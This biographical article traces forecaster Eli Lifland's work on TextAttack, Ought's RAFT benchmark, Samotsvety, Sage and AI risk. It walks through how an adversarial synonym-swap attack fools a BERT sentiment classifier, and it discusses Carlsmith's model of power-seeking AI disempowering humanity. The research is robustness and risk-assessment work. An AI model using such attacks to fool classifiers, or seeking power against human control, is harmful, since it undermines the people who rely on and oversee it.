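# Eli Lifland: his career from Ought and Samotsvety to the AI Futures Project

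## University research and software work at Ought, to January 2022

Eli Lifland is an American forecaster and AI researcher. He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (*50*), he named himself, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen as the people who worked full time on the group's scenario *AI 2027*. Earlier he wrote software at the research non-profit Ought, reached the top of a major forecasting leaderboard with the team Samotsvety, and co-founded the forecasting organisation Sage.

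Judgmental forecasting, one of the main ideas in Lifland's career, means using human reasoning and research to put probabilities on future events, then scoring them once the outcome is known. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) contrasts it with statistical forecasting, which extrapolates from past data. An algorithm can predict Google's advertising revenue in thirty-second steps, but predicting whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion ruling, depended on one's beliefs about the court and the president.

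AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently, and changing the definition can shift a forecast date by years. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Much of Lifland's career has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them consider existential risk from AI a top priority.

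### Adversarial text at the University of Virginia

Lifland earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics at the University of Virginia and did a software internship at Facebook before joining Ought. Ought's team page from about October 2020 describes both degrees as recent. At Virginia he researched the robustness of language models, meaning whether a model that gets a sentence right still gets it right after someone tampers with the wording. His page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists three papers from 2020, all written with John Morris and Yanjun Qi.

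An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Changes to an image can be too slight for a person to see, but any edit to text is visible, so an attacker usually looks for one that preserves the meaning. By 2020 researchers had published many such attacks on text, each with its own code or none, and had tested them on different models and data. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) presented *TextAttack*, a shared software framework that builds any attack from four parts: a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method.

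A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model then in wide use, labelled the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler, an attack from 2019, alters the sentence as follows.

1. The goal function settles what counts as success. Here any wrong label will do, and with only two labels that means "negative".
2. The transformation proposes edits. TextFooler swaps a word for one of its neighbours in an embedding, a map that places words with similar meanings close together. One neighbour of "perfect" is "spotless".
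3. The constraints throw out bad edits. The new word must lie close enough to the old one and be the same part of speech, and a separate model must score the whole new sentence as similar in meaning to the original. Small function words such as "the" stay as they are. "Spotless" passes.
4. The search method decides which edits to try, and in what order. TextFooler ranks the words by how much each one matters to the classifier's answer and works down the list. "Perfect" carries nearly all the praise in this sentence, which makes it the obvious place to start.

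The classifier labelled "Spotless performance by the actor" negative, with 100% confidence.

Splitting attacks up like this lets a researcher change one part and keep the rest. To use TextFooler against a translation system, for example, they only have to write a new goal function. The first release included 16 published attacks and 82 pretrained models to test them on. It also let users train a model on examples that had fooled it. When Morris and colleagues did this with a small neural network for classifying sentiment, its accuracy under attack by TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 77.30% to 61.85%.

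In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked readers whether swaps like "spotless" for "perfect" preserve meaning, a question only readers can settle. The paper defines a successful alteration in terms of a model F, an input x that F classifies correctly, and an altered version x_adv. The alteration succeeds only if the goal G(F, x_adv) and every constraint C₁(x, x_adv), …, Cₙ(x, x_adv) are true. The constraints fall into four families, which the paper illustrates with the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18. Changing the summer's day to a winter's day breaks the constraint on meaning. "I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar, and a line full of misspellings breaks the limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the fourth kind of constraint, because a reader would suspect that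 someone had altered the text.

The team then examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two synonym attacks that were supposed to meet all these conditions. GeneticAttack evolves its edits over many generations. Human judges rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning of film and business reviews. The team set the threshold at 4, where people on average agree that the meaning is preserved. TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One TextFooler edit turned a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". Judges who saw a shuffled mix of real and TextFooler-altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the changes were undetectable. A grammar checker found that 38% of the alterations across the two attacks introduced errors.

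So the team rebuilt TextFooler with tighter constraints. Swapped words now had to score at least 0.9 for similarity, and whole sentences at least 0.98, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The team also used the grammar checker to reject any edit that added a mistake. The meaning ratings on three review datasets rose to 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18, so the second was still just below the threshold. Judges' accuracy at spotting altered sentences dropped to 58.8%. The attack's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%.

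Much of BERT's apparent fragility, then, came from attacks that had changed the meaning of the sentence, so a changed answer may not have been a mistake. How much came from such attacks depends on the thresholds chosen. When only the word-similarity threshold was removed, the attacks' success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check changed it by less than two percentage points. Morris and colleagues also grant that some attackers can accept looser rules. People who share a pirated document, for example, do not care that it looks altered as long as they can read it.

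Again changing one thing at a time, the team found that TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack because its constraints were laxer, not because it searched better. Under identical constraints, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose rules and by 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones, though it needed more than forty times as many queries to the model. The third Virginia paper, on search methods alone, recommended the faster word-ranking search for long texts or tight deadlines and more thorough methods otherwise.

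The two main papers' results on adversarial training seem to conflict. Training on adversarial examples helped the small network in the *TextAttack* paper considerably, but the companion paper found no significant gain in robustness for BERT. The software kept generating new examples against the model as it trained in the first paper, whereas the team added one fixed batch to the training data in the second. This difference may explain the results, but neither paper tests it.

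TextAttack is open-source code from the BERT period, and far larger models have since replaced BERT in most of its uses.

### Ought and the first version of Elicit

Ought wanted to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning", meaning to help with questions whose answers can't be quickly checked, such as whether to have a medical procedure. Machine learning works best with plenty of data or fast feedback. Ought therefore worried about a version of the alignment problem in which developers build systems to maximise whatever is easy to count, such as retweets or video views, rather than good judgement. By October 2020 it had announced $3.8 million in donations, including about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, and $900,000 from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Ought's board.

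Until the end of 2019, Ought mostly ran experiments with people. In one, participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Ought hoped that many small checks could add up to a reliable verdict on something too big for one person to check. The method caught some bad arguments, but participants disagreed a lot about individual steps.

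In 2020 Ought moved on to building a software tool named Elicit, and chose judgmental forecasting as the first kind of reasoning it would support. The early version automated little of the reasoning. Forecasters entered their beliefs as ranges or percentiles, such as a 20% chance that a number would fall between two values. Elicit turned these into a probability curve, even if they overlapped or were inconsistent, and showed what else they implied. It also stored notes and past versions, so forecasters could look back after the event and see which consideration had misled them. People also used it to compare their AI timelines.

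Ought also chose forecasting because a method that worked for long-range questions would show how to hand difficult thinking to machines when nobody can check the result directly. The method would have to overcome two obstacles. A system that learns by imitating people probably will not get far beyond them, and a system that learns from reward needs to find out quickly whether it was right, which is impossible with a forecast about a distant year. Ought planned for language models to suggest relevant factors, then sub-questions, then whole breakdowns of a problem, while the human gradually moved from author to reviewer. Most of this was still to come in October 2020.

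Lifland joined Ought around this time. The team page that records his degrees lists him as a software engineering intern, and the newest item on that copy of the site is the October 2020 announcement of Elicit. By September 2021, a research paper listed Ought as his affiliation and marked only his co-author Neel Alex as an intern, so Lifland had very probably joined the regular staff by then. *Eli Lifland*, a short profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, confirms that he worked on Elicit. None of these sources gives his start date, the date his post changed, or the parts of Elicit he built.

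Ought's product changed while Lifland worked there. By March 2021 Ought was advertising jobs on "an AI research assistant" that could brainstorm research questions, search for datasets and find relevant publications. By August 2022 it had spent a year developing Elicit for broad reviews of empirical literature. Forecasters were no longer the main audience, but the work was still linked to alignment through a design that supervised the steps of a system's reasoning instead of its outcomes.

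### RAFT

Lifland's best-documented work at Ought is *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether language models could soon take over the sorting and labelling that people give to research assistants. Lifland and Alex were joint first authors, and the paper appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

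RAFT has 11 tasks with practical uses, such as deciding whether a sentence from a medical case report concerns a drug's side effects, or whether a paper belongs in a review of ways to increase charitable giving. Each task comes with written instructions and 50 labelled examples. That number came from experience with Elicit, where users with a few thousand items to get through would label at most about 50 by hand. Models could search the web and learn from other data, but they got no further labelled examples from the task.

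RAFT scores models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of items a model puts in a class that belong there with the share of the class's items that the model finds. The score is averaged over the classes in each task and then over the tasks. For comparison, five crowd workers labelled each of 100 items per task, with the same instructions and examples, and the most common answer counted. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, was the baseline for other models to beat.

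| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types | 0.607 | 0.299 |
| Judging the reading level of news articles | 0.646 | 0.431 |
| Spotting drug side effects | 0.830 | 0.686 |
| Spotting sentences that overrule a legal precedent | 0.917 | 0.937 |
| Identifying AI safety research | 0.609 | 0.656 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.735 | 0.627 |

The crowd workers outperformed GPT-3 on 8 of the 11 tasks. GPT-3 trailed them by the most on a task with 77 types of query, because the 50 examples it was given left at least 27 types with no example. It also did poorly on long documents, because it could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, including the instructions and examples. Without any examples it scored 0.292, worse than always guessing the most common class.

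The human score of 0.735 came from non-experts on a crowd-work platform in 2021, who scored below GPT-3 on the legal and AI safety tasks in the table. Alex and colleagues acknowledged this and asked for stronger human baselines. A lawyer would presumably have done better on precedents, so the score is a poor measure of the best that people can do.

They also predicted that beating even the crowd workers would take "substantial advances in model performance". About eight months later, in May 2022, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* reported 75.8% for a method called T-Few, against 73.5% for the crowd workers and 62.7% for GPT-3. T-Few fine-tunes a model by adjusting a small part of its internal settings on the 50 examples, whereas the GPT-3 test had only placed examples in the prompt. The RAFT team had written in their paper that they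 expected a fine-tuning method to make a stronger baseline.

RAFT is now mainly of historical interest. Its data are still available on Hugging Face, but the leaderboard dates from November 2023 and by June 2026 showed only a runtime error. Elicit, by contrast, claims more than 5 million researchers as users and a search index of 138 million papers in *AI for research & decision-making*. Mohanty and Annamalai (2026), in *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, describe teams of researchers sharing projects with AI agents. Lifland left Ought around January 2022 to start Sage. By then he had become a serious forecaster in his spare time.

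## Forecasting tournaments and the Samotsvety team, 2018 to today

Lifland took up forecasting in about 2018, after reading *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner about people who predict world events unusually well. He started on Good Judgment Open, a public website that grew out of Tetlock's research, but did little there at first. COVID renewed his interest, and in 2020 he became active on Metaculus, a similar site with more questions on science and technology. For about a year he tried to predict on nearly every question there.

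### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting sites mostly grade probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

N is the number of events, fₜ is the probability the forecaster gave to event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The result is the average squared error, which runs from 0 to 1. Good Judgment Open and INFER, the platform where Lifland did best, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2.

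If a question resolves yes, a forecaster who said 80% was off by 0.2 on both "yes" and "no", and scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. One who said 50% scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. If the question had resolved no, the 80% forecast would have scored 1.28. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 80% can expect an average score of 0.32 from saying so, but 0.40 from claiming certainty.

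Some questions are much harder than others, so raw scores are a poor way to compare people who answered different ones. INFER therefore ranked people by relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with the crowd on the same question. If the crowd said 50% in the example above, the forecaster who said 80% gets 0.08 − 0.50 = −0.42. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd, and copying the crowd scores about zero. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) of RAND, the research organisation that then ran the platform, only the last forecast of each day counted, and scoring stopped if a forecaster quit the question. The leaderboards showed a cumulative score, so it helped to be right early and to answer many questions.

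Calibration is a separate test. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still uninformative, for instance by giving every question the same probability, equal to the long-run average.

### Lifland's results

In July 2022 Lifland reviewed his record. The table below shows his standing that summer, and includes one result from his forecasting team, Samotsvety, in a tournament run with *The Economist*.

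| Platform or tournament | Result |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | Brier score of 0.23, against a median of 0.301 |
| INFER, all-time | 1st |
| Metaculus, all-time | 9th |
| Metaculus, Salk tournament on COVID vaccines | 1st |
| Metaculus, two short COVID rounds | 1st and 12th |
| Metaculus, *Economist* tournament 2021 | 2nd |
| Metaculus, Forecasting AI Progress | 15th |
| Hypermind, AI questions for 2022 | 70th of 146 |
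| Manifold, a play-money betting site | 13th by profit |

Lifland thought the gap on Good Judgment Open was somewhat inflated, because other forecasters had pointed him to questions where the crowd looked very wrong. He attributed his Metaculus rank to the number of questions he had answered, and on questions scored at closing time he had only roughly matched the site's community forecast. On Manifold, some of his biggest profits came from moving basketball markets into line with real-money betting odds. He thought his most insightful win was a bet that Carrick Flynn would lose a Democratic congressional primary.

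Matching the community forecast is hard because it combines many people's judgements. When Metaculus analysed its AI questions, the community forecast clearly beat naive baselines.

He was well calibrated on yes/no questions, though perhaps slightly underconfident. He did worse on quantities and dates, where forecasters give a probability distribution over possible answers. Too many outcomes fell at the extremes of his distributions, which he had considered very unlikely. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also take this form.

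### INFER and the Samotsvety team

INFER began its first season in February 2020 as CSET-Foretell, named after the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which ran it. The platform later moved to a laboratory at the University of Maryland as INFER, and RAND relaunched it in September 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). RAND has since shut it down and keeps the final standings in a read-only archive. A total of 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts on the platform.

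Lifland teamed up on INFER with Misha Yagudin, who runs the research firm Arb Research, and Nuño Sempere, then a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. They called the team Samotsvety, which is also the name of a Soviet band, and discussed questions on weekly calls. Others joined later, many of whom had already scored highly elsewhere, and the team's website eventually listed 16 forecasters.

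Samotsvety won the 2020 season with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the second team. It won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the platform's paid forecasters. The 2021 margin was smaller in September 2022, when Samotsvety reported −2.43 against −1.039. Some questions had not yet resolved then, such as who would sit on the Chinese Communist Party's top committee at the end of 2022, which probably explains most of the change.

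Over two seasons, Samotsvety's scores show that it beat the crowd by far more than any other team did. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its home page, took the earlier figures to mean that the team was "around twice as good as the next-best team". Relative scores do not support that ratio, because a score of zero means matching the crowd. By the same arithmetic, Samotsvety would have been fifteen times as good as its nearest rival in 2020.

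Across 20 of Lifland's 2020 questions, as RAND recorded them, he beat the crowd on 14, and his scores sum to about −0.29. He lost 0.22 on the share of O-1 visas (US visas for people of exceptional ability) that would go to Chinese nationals, and later gained 0.27 on how much money facial recognition companies would raise. For 20 questions in the 2021 season, RAND's figures sum to about −1.43. Nearly a third of that came from his score of −0.43 on whether the politician Chen Min'er would join the Chinese committee, about the same gap as between 80% and 50% in the worked example. He scored −0.13 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022.

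Samotsvety's website is inconsistent about his individual rank in 2020. It says the team's three members came 5th, 6th and 7th, with Sempere in the top five and Yagudin 7th, which leaves 6th for Lifland. But his own entry on the same page lists him as first in both seasons. The 2022 version of the page claimed only that he was first all-time, as did Lifland that summer. Late results are unlikely to have raised his rank, because the last of his 2020 questions closed in April 2021. He therefore more likely came sixth of the 152 people RAND ranked that season. Everything on the page is consistent with his coming first in 2021, when 397 people were ranked.

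He was still first on the all-time leaderboard in early 2025. By December 2026, the AI Futures Project's website listed him second. The last question on RAND's list of his scores ended in September 2023, so someone could have overtaken him without his total changing.

Luck on a handful of questions can be ruled out as the explanation for Lifland's all-time rank on INFER, because he had answered dozens. Such luck matters a great deal on smaller leaderboards, such as RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* board in late 2024, where 11 of the top 15 people had answered a single question. Samotsvety lists Good Judgment Open scores for 12 of its members, as a ratio to the median on the questions each one answered. Lifland's ratio is 0.76, and eight of the other eleven members have a better one. The comparison is rough because they answered different questions, but it suggests that he was one good forecaster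 among several in the team, and that part of his lead on INFER came from beating the crowd on more questions.

Competing for rank can also work against a platform's purpose. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), which Sempere co-wrote, compares forecasters to AI systems that learn from reward. Forecasters maximise the score the platform chooses, which may not produce the accurate overall forecast its clients want. For instance, a forecaster who finds decisive evidence gets a better relative score by withholding it, even though sharing it would improve the crowd's forecast.

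### Public forecasts on nuclear war and AI

The team soon began forecasting for outside readers. In October 2021 Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote a report on prediction markets inside companies for Upstart, an AI lending business. In early 2022 the team bet real money that Russia would invade Ukraine, and won.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, people in effective altruism were asking whether to leave big cities. In March 2022 Samotsvety asked eight forecasters to estimate the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the next month. After dropping the highest and lowest answers, the team reached a combined estimate of 24 in a million, with the remaining answers ranging from 7 to 61. It put the chance of a strike on London that month at about 100 in a million. By these estimates, a given person in London had roughly a one in four chance of dying if the strike came.

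By October 2022 the team had raised the London figure to about 0.02% for the next one to three months. It gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon of any kind in Ukraine within a year, and advised leaving London if that happened. It also estimated that a reader who stayed would lose between 2 and 300 hours of life in expectation, but warned that this estimate depended on a long series of debatable choices.

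Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, so the 16% forecast earns a good Brier score of 0.05. A forecast of 5% or 1% would have scored better, but a single outcome can't show which of the three forecasts was most reasonable. The London estimate is even harder to check, because if 0.02% was right, such periods would pass without a strike 4,999 times in 5,000.

In September 2022 the team published forecasts on AI risk. When they discussed a report on AI systems that seek power, almost all of Lifland's teammates gave at least a 5% chance that such systems would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. He had expected them to be very sceptical. In January 2023 the team met to update its AGI timelines at the request of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

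Some of the team's errors are public too. One forecaster gave an 81% chance that the US Supreme Court, in *Moore v. Harper*, would both reject a theory giving state legislatures nearly unchecked power over federal elections and overturn the lower court's ruling. The court rejected the theory but upheld the ruling. In a later review, the forecaster refused to call the error bad luck and blamed several things, including the choice of base rate (how often similar cases had gone that way before).

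In the newest forecast on Samotsvety's website, from October 2024, seven members estimated the chances that various catastrophes would each kill more than a million people in a single year within the following decade. They used a model's estimate where a good one existed, and otherwise usually took the geometric mean of their own odds. This gives more weight to very low estimates than an ordinary average does. For example, 1% and 10% combine to about 3.2% instead of 5.5%. The team still invites consulting requests, but now seems to publish little or nothing.

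### Misses on COVID and AI

In his worst COVID forecasts, Lifland repeatedly underestimated the waves that followed the first, especially once many people had been vaccinated or infected. He had assumed that herd immunity would make the epidemic fade, and had not allowed enough for reinfection, more transmissible variants and vaccine escape. Asked when US deaths would pass one million, he put his forecast as late as Metaculus allowed and lost 212 points. He later thought he should have studied earlier pandemics.

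His forecasting errors about AI matter more for his later career. He and the Hypermind crowd badly underestimated how fast language models would improve on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of subjects. Lifland gave two main reasons. GPT-3 had drawn many researchers into the field, and he had underrated how many easy improvements they would find. He had also neglected the base rate, since models often overtook people quickly on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, this took about a year and a half.

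Lifland placed 15th in the Metaculus AI tournament, partly because he forgot to account for seasonal variation when he projected how many papers researchers would post on the preprint site arXiv. He felt that the tournament mostly tested how well people could extend a trend line and put sensible ranges around it.

The benchmark results changed his forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. The term usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He had started from a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and moved its dates later because he expected shortages of training data and other obstacles.

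| Lifland's forecast | Before the benchmark results | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | Over 10% | About 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | About 2060 | About 2050 |
| Median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2047 | 2033 |

He said the move to 2050 also came from reconsidering his own scepticism and from the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became his colleague. He expected his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to settle between 20% and 60%.

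One reader thought Lifland should go further, arguing that since the benchmark forecasts had all underestimated progress, human-level AI would surely also come sooner than expected. Lifland answered that these were only a few data points, and that an earlier look at Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard, 22 years before Lifland's original median and eight before his revised one. This was another miss in the same direction, though one early result does not refute a median, which leaves half the probability on earlier dates.

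### Tournament skill and long-range forecasts

*Superforecasting* and the tournaments that followed it made a good forecasting record seem like a reason to trust someone on other questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, measured over many questions to reduce the effect of luck. Lifland meets that standard on INFER. But in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated large tournaments and found that the winner is less likely than one would think to be among the very best forecasters, because with hundreds of entrants, some of the less accurate ones will have a lucky run. Lifland has succeeded repeatedly across seasons and sites, which removes much of this concern.

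The bigger difficulty is that INFER's questions mostly resolved within months and concerned things like visa numbers, company revenues and export controls. A forecaster could look up past figures, see the result and adjust. Transformative AI has no past cases to look up, and forecasts of it may not resolve for decades. Lifland did worst in the two AI contests, which were the closest to that subject. *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* argues that effective altruists overrate how far forecasters' judgement can be trusted, even if the wider public underrates it.

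His record is therefore good evidence that he weighs ordinary evidence well and admits mistakes, but much weaker evidence for any date he gives for AGI. Lifland held a similar view in 2022. He called his way of updating his timelines after surprising benchmark results "very brittle", because he was adjusting by feel, with no clear account of which abilities AI still lacked or what would show that they were within reach. He thought very few people had a model good enough to do better, and he had started trying to build one.

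## Founding Sage and turning to AI risk, from 2022

Before AI risk became his main work, Lifland spent about nine months trying to make forecasts useful to decision-makers. This period began with the October 2021 report for the lending company Upstart and ended in July 2022, when he stopped working full-time at Sage.

### Prediction markets and a forecasting prize

Upstart wanted to explore forecasting methods, particularly prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a Democratic election victory trades at $0.54, the traders together put the chance at about 54%. A company that runs a market among its staff hopes to learn what they wouldn't otherwise tell their managers, such as that a deadline is unrealistic.

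*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) advised companies against running a prediction market. Most companies that tried one soon dropped it. Google's stopped after its main advocates left, though Google later started another. Academic studies were encouraging, however. A market at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the usual planning tools suggested otherwise, and a study of three firms found that markets cut the squared error of expert forecasts by up to 25%.

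Yagudin and colleagues were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. They suspected clumsy software, the awkwardness of a market that exposes colleagues' excuses, and the difficulty of writing good questions. A good question has to cover something employees know about and managers are unsure about, and have an outcome nobody can dispute. Even a market that made decisions 20% better might not last, because the improvement could be too small to notice. They allowed exceptions for limited uses and for questions about the wider economy.

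Lifland had similar doubts about public forecasting sites. He knew of few cases in which a crowd's forecast had changed an important decision, and he partly blamed the scoring. He had chased a high Metaculus rank by answering nearly every question, and later thought he should have studied a few important ones in depth instead. He had also given in to the incentive to keep his reasoning to himself.

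In February 2022, *Impactful Forecasting Prize for forecast writeups on curated Metaculus questions*, by Lifland, Sam Glover and Yagudin, offered $4,000 for the best public reasoning on 25 questions, work that the leaderboards discouraged. The EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker, provided the money. The organisers chose the questions by scoring 50 candidates, giving double weight to the importance of the decisions at stake. Lifland or Yagudin forecast each chosen question first, and they planned to judge entries mainly by how much they changed the judges' minds.

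Lifland and Yagudin hoped the Impactful Forecasting Prize would attract 100 entries from 25 people, but it received 13 from eight. In *Impactful Forecasting Prize Results and Reflections* (2022), they blamed late publicity and the war in Ukraine, which was occupying forecasters. Still, the entries were better than they had expected. The winner, Ryan Beck, reviewed the research on whether genetic engineering would raise IQ by at least 10 points by 2050, and Lifland lowered his own forecast from 56% to 50%. Another entry, on when carbon capture would cost less than $50 a ton, moved Lifland's median date from 2039 to 2055.

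Another problem was that the judging rule gave entrants a reason to write one-sided essays, so the judges also began to reward entries that made them more confident in a forecast or gave later forecasters something to build on. Beck suggested that the original rule had put people off. He already agreed with most of the judges' forecasts, so he had little chance of changing their minds.

### Sage's pilot

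Lifland began working full time on Sage in mid-January 2022, and it was formally founded in April. Aaron Ho was the founding engineer, and Yagudin advised part time. The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded Sage. FTX collapsed that November. Sage planned to build a pilot forecasting platform and pay a team of forecasters to answer questions that mattered to high-impact research. A paid team could concentrate on those questions without worrying about a leaderboard.

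The founders thought the test version of the platform was decent, but the forecasting itself went less well. They said this was because good forecasters had little time to spare and it was hard to turn the main disagreements about AI governance into questions with a clear answer by a set date. For instance, people might disagree about whether governments would respond adequately to a serious AI accident, but a forecasting question would first have to define "adequately". The Upstart report had described much the same problem inside companies.

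Lifland stepped down from the full-time role in July. He had come to think that AI alignment was extremely important and that crowd forecasting would not do much to solve it. He remained Sage's president and has since advised it, at first usually for one to five hours a week.

### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

On leaving, Lifland wrote a document called "Experiment: Becoming an AI Thinker". He planned to read about AI risk and write down his thoughts, to find out whether he was suited to thinking about it. He first planned to read a series of debates between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are very pessimistic about alignment, and people who disagreed with them. Yagudin suggested a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy instead. Lifland and Yagudin read it section by section, wrote up their thoughts and discussed them for about an hour and a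 half, three or four times a week. The report and its published reviews took them at least two months.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He breaks the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six are true is then the product:

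P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The vertical bar means "given". Lifland later wrote a review with his own figures.

| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
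| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| 5. This goes as far as permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 30% |

Lifland and Carlsmith agreed on when such systems might arrive and on how bad the final outcome would be. Most of the sixfold gap between their estimates comes from the third and fifth premises, on how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a failure from spreading. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and his own for the rest, Lifland's estimate would have been only 8%.

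Both men's estimates later rose. Carlsmith raised his to above 10% in May 2022. In his review, Lifland estimated a 35–40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI, including misuse and other routes the six premises don't cover. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he said 35–40% might be right for misalignment alone.

Lifland objected mainly to Carlsmith's framing of the problem as avoiding a catastrophe. He argued that players in a strategy board game look for positions from which they can be confident of winning. The equivalent for AI would be a lasting state of the world in which nobody deploys a system that takes over. One possible step towards it would be for the major developers to agree to slow down while safer AI systems policed the dangerous ones and helped with alignment research.

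He thought Carlsmith's framing led readers to estimates that were too low. It prompts them to ask whether a particular system will take over, when safety depends on every developer who could build one. People also hesitate to give probabilities near 100% for fear of seeming overconfident, and this caution compounds over six premises. Lowering each premise from 95% to 80% cuts the combined probability from 74% to 26%.

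Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as misuse of AI, disappointing outcomes that fall short of catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that it would make the project harder, but still thought it important to ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they were ideal.

Twelve reviewers, including Lifland, gave overall estimates, ranging from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Lifland's was the third highest, behind those of Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo (65%). The multiplication shows where the reviewers disagree, though with estimates this far apart it can't show who is right. Thorstad, for example, gave the third premise 0.1%, while Lifland gave it 75%.

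Lifland drew on what he had learned to write *My take on What We Owe the Future*, published on 1 September 2022. It responded to the philosopher William MacAskill's new book, *What We Owe the Future*, on why and how people today should protect the long-term future. Lifland strongly agreed that future people matter morally, but he argued that MacAskill underestimated the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, overestimated the risk of stagnation, and did not make his priorities clear enough.

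### Long investigations and crowd forecasts

Carlsmith's report became Lifland's model of useful forecasting. On a site like Metaculus, each person spends at most a few hours on a question. Lifland thought this worked best when forecasters could draw on solid existing research, but research on existential risk from AI was at too early a stage. People did not agree on how to classify the possible catastrophes, and talented forecasters without AI expertise would add little in a few hours. One researcher working for months could produce distinctions and arguments for others to build on, which Lifland often found more valuable than the final estimate.

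In a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lifland applied this view to Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants. He compared them with its earlier AI safety grants and was sceptical of their value, though he did not claim to be very confident that the programme shouldn't exist. He also thought it confusing to call any research project that ends in a number "forecasting", since almost any decision can be framed that way.

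Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, disagreed. He said forecasts from Metaculus, Samotsvety and Manifold had been valuable for decisions in effective altruism, and he would hate to see this work lose priority. He also thought the comparison was unfair, because AI safety had been given more time to develop good ideas and attract talented people. Since the movement was making very large decisions, he wanted it to put more effort into learning how to make them well. Lifland answered that he "would love for this to be true" and would change his mind if he saw a compelling analysis.

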